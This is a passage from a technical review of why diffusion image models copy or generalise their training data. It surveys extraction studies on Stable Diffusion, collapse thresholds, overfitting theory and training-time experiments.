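Different diffusion models trained on the same data also tend to produce similar outputs from the same starting noise. In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared seven diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10. The models differed in architecture (U-Nets and a transformer), training loss, noise process and deterministic sampler. For each pair of models, the team drew 10,000 starting noises and counted how often the two outputs scored above 0.6 on a similarity measure designed to detect copied images. Even the least similar pair exceeded this threshold for 70% of the noises. Other kinds of generative model rarely show such agreement.

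This agreement alone does not imply novelty, because models trained on small sets also agree. They all approximate the exact minimiser and copy the same images. As $n$ grows, the agreement first breaks down, then returns once the models generate new images. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models are then learning the true distribution. But all seven models were trained on the same 50,000 images, so they could share any error those images cause. The face experiment rules this out, although it keeps the architecture fixed.

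To test their conclusion against a known distribution, Zhang and colleagues treated one trained model as the true distribution, generated a training set from it, and trained a second model on that set. The two models agreed on 80% of starting noises. This shows that a diffusion model can recover a complicated distribution of images from samples. A network produced that distribution, though, so it may be unusually easy for another network to learn. Agreement between models also weakens on atypical inputs. When the team used diffusion models to fill in missing parts of images, U-Nets still agreed with each other but much less with transformers.

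### Copies from deployed models

Large training sets don't rule out copying. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) searched for copies in Stable Diffusion, an openly available text-to-image model trained on 160 million images. They took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated training images, generated 500 images for each, and flagged a caption if at least ten of its outputs were nearly identical. They also extracted training images from Imagen, a Google model whose developers had reported that overfitting was not an issue.

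Sharma and Martiniani (2026) report in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* that a search of Stable Diffusion's outputs recovered 94 training images by a strict distance threshold and 109 by visual inspection. That is about one for every 3,000 of the captions most likely to produce a copy. On CIFAR-10, a similar search through about a million outputs from 16 models, each trained on half the dataset, recovered 1,280 training images, or 2.6% of the dataset.

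Looser definitions of copying give higher rates. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022) generated images from training captions with Stable Diffusion and found that about 1.9% were strongly similar to a training image, after a search of less than 0.6% of the training data. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2023) instead used 100,000 prompts from real users, with the later version 2.1, and compared the outputs with about 400 million training images. About 1.2% of the outputs passed the same similarity threshold. The true rate is probably higher, because the search covered only about 40% of the data, though a few of the matches were images that only shared simple textures.

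Duplicates explain part of the copying, since an image that occurs hundreds of times in the data has hundreds of times the weight in the training loss. But Stable Diffusion 2.1 still copied after its developers had removed at least some of the duplicates from its training data. Somepalli and colleagues found that captions matter about as much. In their experiments, models without text prompts often did not copy at all, and giving a duplicated image many different captions reduced copying. This may be because a text-to-image model has to learn a separate distribution for each caption. If a very specific caption occurs with only one picture, then $n = 1$ for that caption, however large the whole dataset is.

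Ordinary sampling also doesn't reveal everything a model has stored. Sharma and Martiniani added noise to an image and removed it again for thousands of rounds, without a prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.4 often settled on a training image, such as a stock photograph or a picture of a furnished room used by online shops, and stayed on it for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

The newest test sets still cover old models. *Broken Memories* (2026) uses 500 prompts known to trigger copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, and 219 for version 2.1. A larger collection has 3,000 prompts. For the newer SDXL, *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) notes that verified examples of copying remain scarce, so its experiments created some by fine-tuning the model on 51 images. These counts are therefore weak evidence about the image generators of late 2026. For the older models, they show that most outputs are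 new and that copies cluster where an image or its caption has unusual weight in training.

### Maps of hydrogen, where physics allows a check

Nobody can compute the statistics that a faithful model of photographs should reproduce. Simulations of the universe make better tests because the physical parameters behind each image are known. Pan and Kern (2026), in *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models*, trained U-Nets on $n = 64$ to $32{,}768$ simulated maps of hydrogen gas, each 128 by 128 pixels ($d = 16{,}384$).

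A generated map was counted as a copy if it was closer to some training map than 95% of training maps are to their nearest neighbours. For a medium-sized network, the share of novel maps rose from 0.338 at $n = 512$ to 1 at $n = 1024$. For a network with twice as many channels, it rose from 0.174 to 0.836 over the same range. Every run had the same number of training steps, so networks with small datasets trained on each map many more times. This partly determines the dataset size at which networks shift from copying to generating novel maps.

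Pan and Kern then tested the maps' fidelity by comparing their pixel values and power spectrum (the strength of the variation at each length scale) with those of real simulations. For a second test, they trained models to generate maps for a requested density of matter in the universe, and used a separate network to estimate the density from each generated map. For 32 densities from simulations outside the training set, they checked whether the requested value fell within the central 68% of the estimates.

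| Training maps | Copies? | Pixel values and power spectrum | Requested density inside the 68% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | yes | good match | 9 of 32 |
| 1,024 | no | poor match | 15 of 32 |
| 4,096 | no | better match | 25 of 32 |
| 32,768 | no | better match | 24 of 32 |
| Real simulations | – | – | 27 of 32 |

With 64 training maps, the model passed the statistical comparison because it was copying real maps. The estimated densities were right on average, but the maps for any one density were nearly identical, so the range of estimates was about 2.5 times too narrow. With 1,024 maps, the model no longer made copies, but its maps were inaccurate and lacked about a third of the large-scale variation and the densest spots. Matching the physics well took about four times as much data as producing new maps.

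Models trained on 4,096 or more maps did nearly as well as real simulations at the 68% level, even though $n = 4{,}096$ is only a quarter of $d$. At the 95% level, even models trained on 32,768 maps fell short. The study covers one set of simulations and one physical parameter, with a single training set of each size. It is still some of the better evidence for fidelity, because it tests something other than how the outputs look.

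### The contradiction as an argument

We can now state the puzzle as four claims that cannot all be true:

1. No method can learn every distribution in a broad smoothness class without a number of samples exponential in $d$.
2. Image distributions are as hard to learn as the worst members of that class.
3. Image datasets are far smaller than the bound requires.
4. Trained diffusion models come close to the true distribution in the sense that the bound uses, such as total variation or KL divergence.

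The lower bound is a theorem, and the face experiment used $10^5$ images, far fewer than the roughly $10^{3202}$ that the bound requires for a density with two derivatives. So at least one of the two remaining claims, about how hard images are and how good the models are, is false.

The usual explanation is that images have structure, which makes them much easier to learn than the worst case. Only a family of candidate distributions can be hard to learn, because a method that ignores the data and always outputs one particular distribution has zero error on that distribution. Structure helps by making the family smaller, provided that the network's inductive bias favours the candidates that remain.

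The claim that trained models are close to the truth is also unproven, and agreement between networks cannot prove it. Write $f_S$ for the denoiser that training produces from a dataset $S$, and $\bar f$ for its average over all datasets of size $n$. At any noisy image $y$, the expected squared distance from the ideal denoiser $f^\star$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f_S(y) - f^\star(y)\|^2 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|f_S(y) - \bar f(y)\|^2}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\|\bar f(y) - f^\star(y)\|^2}_{\text{squared bias}}.$$

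For two networks trained on independent datasets $S$ and $S'$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f_S(y) - f_{S'}(y)\|^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|f_S(y) - \bar f(y)\|^2.$$

The ideal denoiser does not appear in the second equation, so agreement measures variance and gives no information about bias. For example, $f(y) = y$ agrees with itself perfectly but removes no noise. Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as near-zero variance, and treat image quality as a sign of low bias but not a guarantee. On artificial images for which the best possible denoising error is known, they found that networks came close to that error in some cases and had clearly higher error in others. The agreement between U-Nets and transformers adds a little evidence of low bias, because a bias peculiar to one architecture would have made their outputs differ, though a bias common to both would not.

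The claim may be false even for a model that looks perfect, because total variation and KL divergence heavily penalise tiny errors when the data lie on a thin set. If photographs lie on a thin surface in pixel space, a model whose outputs scatter around that surface by a thousandth of a grey level gets the worst possible score on both measures.

Comparing samples directly could not settle the matter either without further assumptions. If coin flips set the switches in the bump densities with $10^{3200}$ cells, the data look exactly like draws from the average of all these densities until two samples fall into the same cell, which takes around $10^{1600}$ samples. A model could therefore miss every bump and still pass any test that uses a feasible number of samples. Evidence for fidelity has to come from particular statistics, as with the hydrogen maps, or from artificial data with a known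 distribution.

If the models are less faithful than they look, the conflict with the theorem weakens, but their results still need explaining. Low variance alone is easy to achieve, and so are realistic images if copies are allowed. The trained networks combine low variance with varied, realistic images that are not copies, and they do so with $10^5$ examples. A method without a suitable bias would be unlikely to do this, so the face experiment is good evidence of structure that the network can use, although it does not measure error.

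However, structure in the data can't be the whole explanation. Faces have the same structure whether the training set contains 100 of them or 100,000, yet the same U-Net copied its training images when trained on 100.

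## Why the exact minimiser of the training loss copies its data

About 100,000 samples are enough to learn a normal distribution in 6400 dimensions when its covariance is known. But a diffusion model that reached the exact minimum of its training loss on those samples would generate only copies of them. Keeping the sample to be copied undetermined until the noise has fallen to a tenth of the data's standard deviation would take about $10^{6414}$ samples. This exponential requirement is specific to one estimator, the exact minimiser $\hat f$. It does not depend on bump densities or the worst case, and it appears even on data that other methods learn easily.

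### One training point against all the others

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be independent draws from a normal distribution with unit variance in each of $d$ directions, and let $y = x_1 + \sigma z$. This is what the sampler's state looks like at noise level $\sigma$, because a draw from $\hat p_\sigma$ is a random training point plus noise. Before rescaling, the softmax weight of $x_1$ is

$$\exp\!\big(-\|y-x_1\|^2/2\sigma^2\big) = \exp\!\big(-\|z\|^2/2\big) \approx e^{-d/2},$$

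since $\|z\|^2$ is close to $d$ in high dimension. The weight of any other training point, averaged over where that point might lie, is

$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}\right)^{d/2} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|y\|^2}{2(1+\sigma^2)}\right) \approx \left(1+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right)^{-d/2} e^{-d/2},$$

because $\|y\|^2$ is close to $d(1+\sigma^2)$. There are about $n$ such points, so $x_1$ outweighs all of them together when

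$$\ln n < \frac{d}{2}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The two sides are equal at the critical noise level

$$\sigma_c^2 = \frac{1}{n^{2/d}-1}.$$

Below $\sigma_c$, the exact minimiser returns the training image $x_1$ almost exactly. The deterministic sampler then follows $dy/d\sigma = (y - x_1)/\sigma$, so $y$ moves in a straight line to $x_1$, and the gap between them shrinks in proportion to $\sigma$.

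Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, derived this threshold for data in two Gaussian clusters and called the event collapse. For clusters of unit variance, the collapse time is $t_C = \tfrac12 \ln\!\big(1 + 1/(n^{2/d}-1)\big)$, which the conversion $\sigma^2 = e^{2t}-1$ turns into the expression for $\sigma_c^2$. They also addressed a weak point in the short derivation, which is that a sum of exponentials can differ greatly from its average because a few rare datasets may dominate the average. Using methods from the physics of glasses, they found that the sum settles near its average as long as $\sigma$ is above $\sigma_c$. Below $\sigma_c$ the typical sum is smaller than the average, so $x_1$ dominates even more. They describe their results as having the rigour of theoretical physics, so this is not a full proof.

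With $d = 6400$ and $n = 10^5$, the formula gives $\sigma_c \approx 17$. The sampler commits to one training image while the picture still looks like pure static. This seems too early, but the evidence from many pixels adds up. Picking one image out of 100,000 takes about 16.6 bits of information. A pixel buried under noise 17 times its own spread supplies only 0.0026 bits, and 6400 independent pixels supply 16.6. (The threshold is sharp only in the limit of large $d$. Here, chance differences in the noise can shift the moment of commitment to anywhere between roughly $\sigma = 14$ and $\sigma = 20$.)

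The same counting argument applies to data with any distribution. Biroli and colleagues express it in terms of volume. The noise around each training point fills a ball of radius about $\sigma\sqrt d$, and collapse begins when $n$ such balls no longer cover the region that noised data occupy. Equivalently, $\hat f$ copies when the noisy image contains more than $\ln n$ units of information about the clean one. Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026) extend this criterion to denoisers that use only part of the image in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*. Neighbouring pixels in photographs resemble each other, so 6400 of them provide less information than 6400 independent ones, and collapse comes later than the Gaussian formula predicts.

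To test the volume criterion on real images, Biroli and colleagues trained large U-Nets on 2,000 ImageNet pictures of pandas and seashores, and on 200 pictures from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. They split a sampling run into two copies at a chosen noise level, gave each copy fresh noise from there on, and checked whether both ended at the same training image. The noise level at which the copies began to agree matched the criterion's prediction well. The datasets had to be this small because, with more images, the networks could not represent the abrupt changes in $\hat f$ at low noise.

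Above $\sigma_c$, many training points share the weight, and the exact minimiser $\hat f$ is close to the correct denoiser $f^\star$. In the panda experiment, sampling runs settled on an animal or a beach well before they settled on a particular photograph. According to Mirafzali and Marinescu, the same sequence occurs in discrete diffusion.

### Fewer dimensions postpone the choice

If the data vary in only $k$ of the $d$ directions, they lie on a flat $k$-dimensional surface. Noise perpendicular to the surface adds the same amount to $y$'s squared distance from every training point, so it cancels out of the softmax. The calculation is then the same, with $k$ in place of $d$. The table gives noise relative to the data's standard deviation along each direction in which they vary.

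| Directions of variation $k$ | Critical noise $\sigma_c$ for $n = 10^5$ | Samples needed for $\sigma_c = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 6400 | 17 | $10^{6414}$ |
| 300 | 3.5 | $10^{301}$ |
| 30 | 0.93 | $10^{30}$ |
| 5 | 0.10 | $10^{5}$ |

Reducing the number of directions from 6400 to 30 removes almost all of the exponent, but the number of samples required is still far larger than any dataset. With 100,000 samples, the choice of a training sample is delayed until $\sigma = 0.1$ only if the data vary in about five directions or fewer.

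Achilli, Ambrogioni and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Diffusion under the Manifold Hypothesis*, work out the low-dimensional case more generally. They generate data by mapping $k$ random numbers to $d$ pixels and keep the variance of each pixel fixed at 1. The $k$ directions then share a total variance of $d$, which gives

$$\sigma_c^2 = \frac{d/k}{n^{2/k}-1}.$$

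For $d = 6400$, $k = 30$ and $n = 10^5$, this gives $\sigma_c = 13.6$, not far below the 17 for data that fill the whole space. The ratio of $\sigma_c$ to the spread along each direction is still 0.93, but that spread is now 14.6, because the total variation between images can be just as large when it is confined to a few directions. Reducing $\sigma_c$ to a tenth of one pixel's standard deviation would take about $10^{65}$ samples.

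Data on a curved surface behave similarly. Achilli and colleagues bend the flat surface by passing each pixel through a function such as the hyperbolic tangent, then use a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics to find the new threshold, which has the same exponential dependence on $(\ln n)/k$. They conclude that highly structured data escape the curse of dimensionality. This is true in that the exponent no longer grows with $d$, though it still grows with $k$.

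A sampler that follows the exact minimiser brings $\hat p_\sigma$ closest to the true distribution in KL divergence when it stops at a noise level below $\sigma_c$, where every output is a blurred copy of a single training point. Stopping earlier would avoid the copying, but the outputs would contain so much noise that the divergence would be larger.

### Overfitting that does harm

A network might come very close to the exact minimum of its loss and still generalise, as often happens in ordinary regression. A large network can fit noisy training labels perfectly and still predict well on new inputs, which researchers call benign overfitting. As the network grows, its test error may fall, peak at the size where a perfect fit becomes possible, and then fall again, a pattern known as double descent.

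Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*, prove that a denoiser cannot have it both ways unless the dataset is enormous. Suppose that its score is close to the empirical score on noised training data and close to the true score on fresh data, at all noise levels down to $\sigma$. Then

$$n \ge \big(8\sqrt{d}\,\sigma\big)^{-d'/2},$$

where $d'$ is a measure of the data's effective dimension that equals $k$ for data spread evenly over a smooth $k$-dimensional surface. The theorem holds for sufficiently small $\sigma$ and any network architecture.

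The proof uses the same balls around the training points as the volume argument. If a score is close to both targets, the targets are close to each other, and so $\hat p_\sigma$ is close to $p_\sigma$. But $\hat p_\sigma$ puts nearly all its mass within about $\sigma\sqrt d$ of the training points. Let $r = 8\sqrt d\,\sigma$ be the radius of the balls. When $r$ is small, a new sample falls within $r$ of a given training point with probability about $r^{d'}$, so the balls can cover the data only if $n$ is at least about $r^{-d'}$. The theorem halves the exponent to absorb constants.

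The bound is numerically weak. It is informative only when $\sigma$ is below $1/(8\sqrt d)$, which is about 0.0023 for CIFAR-10. At 0.002, the lowest noise level that Karras and colleagues use, data with $d' = 30$ would need only about six images to satisfy it. The bound is useful in the limit of small noise, where the required $n$ grows to infinity for any data with positive dimension. No finite dataset is therefore large enough to keep both losses small all the way down to zero noise.

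A linear denoiser shows why regression is more forgiving. Take $n < d$ samples with unit variance in every direction. There are then at least $d - n$ directions in which the samples do not vary at all. In regression the training inputs never explore those directions, so many solutions fit equally well, and training tends to pick one that ignores them, which can be harmless. In denoising, the added noise explores every direction, so the loss has a single minimiser. Along the empty directions it returns zero, as if the data had no variance there, although the right answer is to multiply $y$ by $1/(1+\sigma^2)$. The squared score error per empty direction is

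$$\frac{1}{\sigma^4(1+\sigma^2)},$$

or about 9,900 at $\sigma = 0.1$. Such a denoiser is too simple to copy anything, since its sampler produces random mixtures of the training images. It overfits badly all the same.

Farghly and colleagues also trained U-Nets of seven widths on the first 1,000 images of CIFAR-10, for a million steps each, and measured the error on 10,000 held-out images. The narrowest networks produced poor images. Networks of intermediate width generalised, and the widest went on to reproduce the training set. As width grew, the test error fell and then rose, with no second descent.

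### How many noise draws per image

The theorem is puzzling because denoising score matching is itself a form of regression. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trace its difference from other regression to the number $m$ of noisy versions of each training image that the network sees. They fix $m$ noise vectors per image in advance and train only the output weights of a network with one hidden layer of $H$ units. For Gaussian data, they can compute the network's losses exactly in the limit of large $n$, $d$ and $H$.

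With $m = 1$, the problem is ordinary regression on $n$ pairs, and overfitting is benign. The test loss peaks at $H = n$ and then falls below its earlier minimum. With $m = 2$, the test loss stays above that earlier minimum even after its final descent, and larger $m$ gives worse results. The peak is now at $H = nm$, where the network has enough weights to fit every noisy image, but the test loss starts to rise at a much smaller $H$, about $n$, whatever the value of $m$.

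One noisy version of a training image, paired with its clean target, barely constrains the denoiser at nearby inputs. Many noisy versions with the same target push the denoiser towards returning that image throughout the neighbourhood, as $\hat f$ does. Training still favours a well-behaved function among those that fit the $nm$ pairs, as it does in regression, but here that function approximates $\hat f$. The variance falls after the peak, as in regression, while the bias keeps growing, because extra capacity does not remove the gap between $\hat f$ and $f^\star$.

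The double descent is consistent with the theorem of Farghly and colleagues because their training loss averages over all possible noise, which corresponds to infinite $m$. A network that fits one noisy version of each image perfectly may still have a high loss on other noisy versions of the same images, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Real training is close to the infinite case. Urfin and colleagues estimate that a standard diffusion model sees each CIFAR-10 image with about 2,000 different noise vectors. In their experiments, U-Nets trained on 2,048 small greyscale faces with $m = 8$ had a peak at roughly $nmd$ parameters, or 17 million, though the team does not expect this count to hold for networks in general. For CIFAR-10 with $m = 2{,}000$, the same count gives about 300 billion parameters, thousands of times more than these models have. Practitioners would therefore see only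 the rising part of the curve, which looks like the U shape that Farghly and colleagues found.

When training stopped early in the same experiments, large U-Nets still beat small ones, and more noise draws per image improved the results.

### Isolated images are the easiest to copy

The collapse formula treats every training point alike, because independent normal samples in high dimension are all about equally far apart. Distances between photographs vary more. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Merger and Goldt, 2026) derives a separate threshold for each location. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that a fresh draw from the data lands in a ball around $x$ whose size depends on the noise level. If $n\,q(x)$ is large, many training points fall in the ball and $\hat f$ averages over them. If it is small, any training point there is isolated and $\hat f$ returns it. One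 dataset can contain both kinds of region, so the same model can produce both copies and new images.

They then trained U-Nets on subsets of CIFAR-10 and of the CelebA faces and generated 4,000 images from each. They identified copies with Garnier-Brun and colleagues' rule, which compares an output's distances to its nearest and second-nearest training images. The U-Nets copied training images more often when those images were farther from their ten nearest neighbours, measured by average squared distance. As $n$ grew, copying became rarer overall and persisted longest among the isolated images. The U-Nets copied cars and trucks more often than ships and aeroplanes, which have blue backgrounds and vary less. They also copied faces with hats more often.

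This result follows partly from the rule for identifying copies, because an isolated image's second neighbour is always far away. Held-out photographs showed almost no such trend under a related measure, which suggests that the effect is real, but they are an imperfect control because they lie far from all training images. The networks also changed gradually from averaging to copying, whereas the theory predicts a sharp threshold, which Merger and Goldt did not estimate.

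This account is consistent with Stable Diffusion copying its most duplicated training images, even though they are not isolated, because duplicates add no variety to their neighbourhood. An image that occurs $r$ times has $r$ times the weight, which replaces $n$ by $n/r$ in the collapse condition, so the sampler collapses onto it at a higher noise level.

### Why structure in the data is not enough

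Every kind of structure discussed so far affects only how early sampling with the exact minimiser settles on a training point. For any finite dataset, $\sigma_c$ is above zero and the sampler ends on a training image. With 100,000 faces, it would settle on one early unless faces varied in only a handful of ways.

In the face experiment of Kadkhodaie and colleagues, two exact minimisers would have turned the same starting noise into two different people, each from its own training set. The U-Nets trained on 100,000 faces produced nearly the same face, so they must have differed substantially from $\hat f$ at the noise levels where the details of a face form. The structure of faces can explain why 100,000 examples are enough to determine a good denoiser, but not why training finds that denoiser when $\hat f$ has a lower loss on the same examples.

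## Why training usually stops short of copying

A flexible enough network would reach the exact minimiser $\hat f$ if it trained for long enough. But training starts from a smooth function and changes it gradually, and at low noise $\hat f$ is very steep in places. For the dataset of two numbers at $\sigma = 0.3$, $\tanh(y/\sigma^2)$ has a slope of 11 at zero, whereas the correct denoiser for normal data has a slope of 0.92 everywhere. Gradient descent usually fits gradual functions well before steep ones. Training may therefore end when the network is close to a good denoiser but still far from $\hat f$.

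### Two training times

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured how far apart these two moments are. They trained U-Nets with 4 million parameters on $n = 128$ to $32{,}768$ greyscale faces of 32 by 32 pixels ($d = 1024$), and generated 10,000 images at many points during training. They identified copies by the same rule as Garnier-Brun and colleagues, and measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the mean and covariance of image features between generated and real images, and lower values are better.

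The FID levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the dataset. Copies began to appear after about 300 steps per training image:

$$\tau_{\text{gen}} \approx 100{,}000, \qquad \tau_{\text{mem}} \approx 300\,n.$$

With 1,024 faces, copying starts after about 300,000 training steps, and with 32,768 faces it would start after about 10 million. By these figures, a network trained on about 330 faces would start copying just as its images become good, and with fewer faces it would start before then. Overfitting begins before the network produces copies. The training and test losses at low noise were almost identical at first, then separated at a time that also grew in proportion to $n$.

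Repetition alone can't explain why larger datasets delay copying. Each step used 512 images, so at 300 steps per image the network had used every image about 150,000 times when copying began, regardless of $n$. Copying might therefore have depended only on how often each image was used. Bonnaire and colleagues tested this by using the whole dataset in every step, so that the number of times each image was used depended on the number of steps and not on $n$. Larger datasets still delayed copying in proportion to $n$.

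Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the same proportionality in much larger networks. They trained U-Nets with half a billion parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10. After 262,144 steps, copies made up about 1% of the outputs for the largest dataset and 100% for the smaller ones. When they stopped training on 16,384 images just before copying began, the model had an FID of 5.4 and produced no copies. Further training made the FID worse. The delay before copying also grew in proportion to $n$ when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, and when they trained a text diffusion model on 64 to 1,024 short passages from Wikipedia.

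### Why the delay grows with the dataset

Bonnaire and colleagues derived the two times in a model simple enough to solve. It is a random-feature model, a network with one hidden layer of $H$ units in which training adjusts only the outgoing weights. The loss is quadratic in those weights, and gradient descent reduces the error independently along each of $H$ directions. These are the eigenvectors of a matrix that records how the hidden units vary together over the noisy training data. Along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the error after training time $\tau$ is proportional to

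$$\exp\!\left(-c\,\frac{d}{H}\,\lambda\,\tau\right),$$

where $c$ depends on the noise level. For normally distributed data and $H \gg n \gg d$, the eigenvalues fall into separate groups.

| Number of directions | Size of eigenvalue | Time to learn | Effect of learning them |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d$ | $H/d$ | constant | training and test loss both fall |
| $n$ | $H/n$ | $n/d$ | training loss falls, test loss rises |
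| the rest | constant | – | neither loss changes |

The $d$ fast directions carry what all the samples have in common, and the $n$ slow ones carry the details of individual samples. In simulations, the error of the learned score levelled off at about $\sqrt{d/n}$ between the two times. More data thus makes the learned score more accurate and allows more time before overfitting.

Favero and colleagues extended the argument to kernel methods, which predict the output at a new point from its similarity to the training points. Very wide networks behave like this if their parameters barely move during training, which researchers call the lazy regime. At low noise, the empirical score differs from the true one mainly by a pull towards each training point, felt only within a distance of about $\sigma$. Only noisy versions of that one point help the network to learn its pull, and they make up $1/n$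 of the training signal. This leads to the bound

$$\tau_{\text{mem}} \gtrsim \frac{n}{\sigma^{\nu}},$$

where $\nu$ depends on the smoothness of the kernel (1 for one standard type of network, 2 for the random-feature model). Small networks followed this scaling in experiments, even when their parameters were free to move far.

The argument may also explain why deployed models copy some images and not others. An image that occurs $r$ times supplies $r/n$ of the training signal, so the delay before the model copies it should be $r$ times shorter. A training run much too short for the model to copy an ordinary image could still be long enough for it to copy one that occurs hundreds of times.

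Farghly, Rebeschini and colleagues (2025) give a proof that needs no kernel. In *Implicit Regularisation in Diffusion Models*, they analyse how much the learned score changes when one training sample is replaced. If it changes little, the training and test losses must be close. For stochastic gradient descent with a rapidly decaying learning rate and some standard safeguards, they bound the gap between the losses by the number of training steps, raised to a power below one, divided by the number of samples $n$. This bound goes to zero as $n$ grows, even if the number of steps grows in proportion to $n$. It does not give a time at which copying starts. They also show that large sampler steps, and stopping the sampler before the noise reaches zero, limit the influence of single samples.

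### Network size and learning rate

A network too small to represent $\hat f$ can't copy however long it trains. As Marion and Wu recount, Yoon and colleagues found in 2023 that diffusion models copy when the dataset is small enough and generalise otherwise, and Buchanan and colleagues studied in 2025 how much capacity a network needs to memorise samples from a mixture of Gaussians. In the random-feature model, the limit is $n = H$, where the number of samples equals the number of hidden units. With more samples than that, the network still overfits somewhat but can no longer memorise the data.

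Limited capacity may have helped prevent copying in the face experiment of Kadkhodaie and colleagues, who trained a network with 7.6 million parameters on 100,000 faces, or 640 million pixel values. It can't explain the results of Favero and colleagues, whose network had about ten parameters for every pixel value in its largest training set and started to copy when they trained it for longer.

The learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of each training step, also affects whether a model memorises its data. Near a minimum of the loss with curvature $\lambda$, one step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1 - \eta\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above $2/\eta$, the distance grows with every step, so training can't settle there. Marion and Wu, with Gérard Biau and Claire Boyer, showed in 2025 that this prevents memorisation when the learning rate is large, because the loss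 is typically sharply curved at its global minimum. Their argument concerns where training can end, but most models stop training long before they converge.

### A test on CIFAR-10

Marion and Wu then compared these explanations in one set of experiments. They trained U-Nets with 3 to 201 million parameters on the first 2,048 to 16,384 images of CIFAR-10, varying the batch size (the number of images per training step) from 16 to 128 and the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0004. They took copying to begin when the test loss separated from the training loss, and measured fidelity with a version of the Wasserstein distance computed on image features.

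| Change | Onset of copying | Best fidelity before it |
|---|---|---|
| More training images | later, in proportion to $n$ | better |
| Larger network | sooner | better |
| Larger batch | sooner, in proportion to batch size | worse |
| Higher learning rate | sooner by less than the increase in rate, if at all | better |

The results for dataset and network size are a problem for any account based on the ratio of parameters to samples. Adding data and shrinking the network both lower this ratio and delay copying, but adding data improves the images while shrinking the network makes them worse.

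The result for batch size is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiments. If the onset were always proportional to $n$ divided by the batch size, it would not depend on $n$ when every step uses the whole dataset, but Bonnaire and colleagues found that it does. Favero and colleagues found that the number of steps hardly changed between small batches and the full dataset. Perhaps the effect holds only for small batches like those Marion and Wu tried.

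Surprisingly, even as the generated images turned into copies of the training data, their distance to the training set stayed almost equal to their distance to the test set. By the triangle inequality, these two distances can't differ by more than the distance between the training and test sets, which is small because both come from the same distribution. A model that copies its training data can therefore score almost equally well on both sets.

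Both distances also unexpectedly fell, rose and fell again during training. For a while, the model had a low training loss but generated images far from the true distribution. Splitting the loss by noise level did not explain this, and similar experiments on ImageNet did not show the effect.

Marion and Wu conclude that copying is absent in large models largely because training stops early and the time to copying grows in proportion to $n$. At 300 steps per image, the 160 million training images of Stable Diffusion would take 48 billion steps. The figure of 300 will not carry over exactly, because it comes from small networks trained by stochastic gradient descent with momentum, and the more common method, Adam, needs far fewer steps. Still, a delay proportional to $n$ makes widespread copying unlikely at that scale. In their view, the open question is what a model learns before copying begins,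 and how its outputs can be both faithful and new.

Biferale and Buzzicotti (2026), in *Generative AI in Turbulence*, also adopt the account based on two training times, but add that no complete theory explains why very large networks learn a smooth distribution first. The kernel arguments explain the delay before copying for networks in the lazy regime, but these networks are poor generators.

### Overfitting without copies

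Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues analysed lazy networks in more detail, through kernels that depend on the inner product of two inputs. They let $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion and assumed that the data have mean zero and no heavy tails. The kernel can approximate $\hat f$ as closely as desired, so it does not rule out copying. Training nevertheless passes through three phases, which are easiest to describe by the denoiser's output for a noisy version of a new image.

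| Training time | Output for a new noisy image | Training loss | Error on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to order $d$ | the image, shrunk according to the estimated covariance | falling | falls to its minimum |
| higher powers of $d$ | zero, the mean of the data | near zero | the variance of the data |
| longer than any power of $d$ | the nearest training image | near zero | twice the variance |

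In the first phase the network learns the covariance of the data, and its error on new images is lowest at a training time proportional to $d$. After that it begins to fit a separate correction around each training image. As these corrections account for more of the reduction in training loss, the network gradually loses what it learned about the covariance.

In the middle phase, the denoiser returns the right training image for any noisy version of it and zero for practically everything else. It has overfitted completely, but a sampler that starts from random noise does not find the training images. In high dimension, its path is nearly orthogonal to all of them, and each correction acts only in a narrow region. With a denoiser that returns zero at every noise level, the sampler's equation becomes $dy/d\sigma = y/\sigma$, which shrinks every starting point to the mean of the data. The model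 would then generate neither new images nor old ones. (The proof about generated samples covers the first phase and only the beginning of the second.)

Even at its best, such a model generates only a Gaussian distribution. The sampler's path never enters the regions where the denoiser is nonlinear, so the outputs depend on the data only through the mean and covariance. A dataset of faces and a dataset of random noise would give the same outputs if they had the same mean and covariance. To generate anything other than a Gaussian, the network must learn its own features or have a suitable architecture, such as a convolutional one, or the data must be truly low-dimensional. The theory therefore explains how a model can produce new samples, but not how trained U-Nets generate faces.

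A copying time that exceeds every power of $d$ seems to contradict the experiments, in which copying starts after a time proportional to $n$. Part of the difference is in what each result counts as memorisation. In the kernel theory, the corrections around training images start to form at a time of about $n$, which is when the training and test losses separate. The random-feature calculation also concerns the losses, not the outputs. The bound of Favero and colleagues holds $d$ fixed and has a constant that depends on $d$, so the true delay can grow much faster when $d$ and $n$ increase together.

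The U-Nets produced copies at a time proportional to $n$, fairly soon after their training and test losses separated, so they evidently skip most of the long middle phase. This is probably because they do not train in the lazy regime and because photographs vary in far fewer directions than the theory assumes, but nobody has shown which reason matters more.

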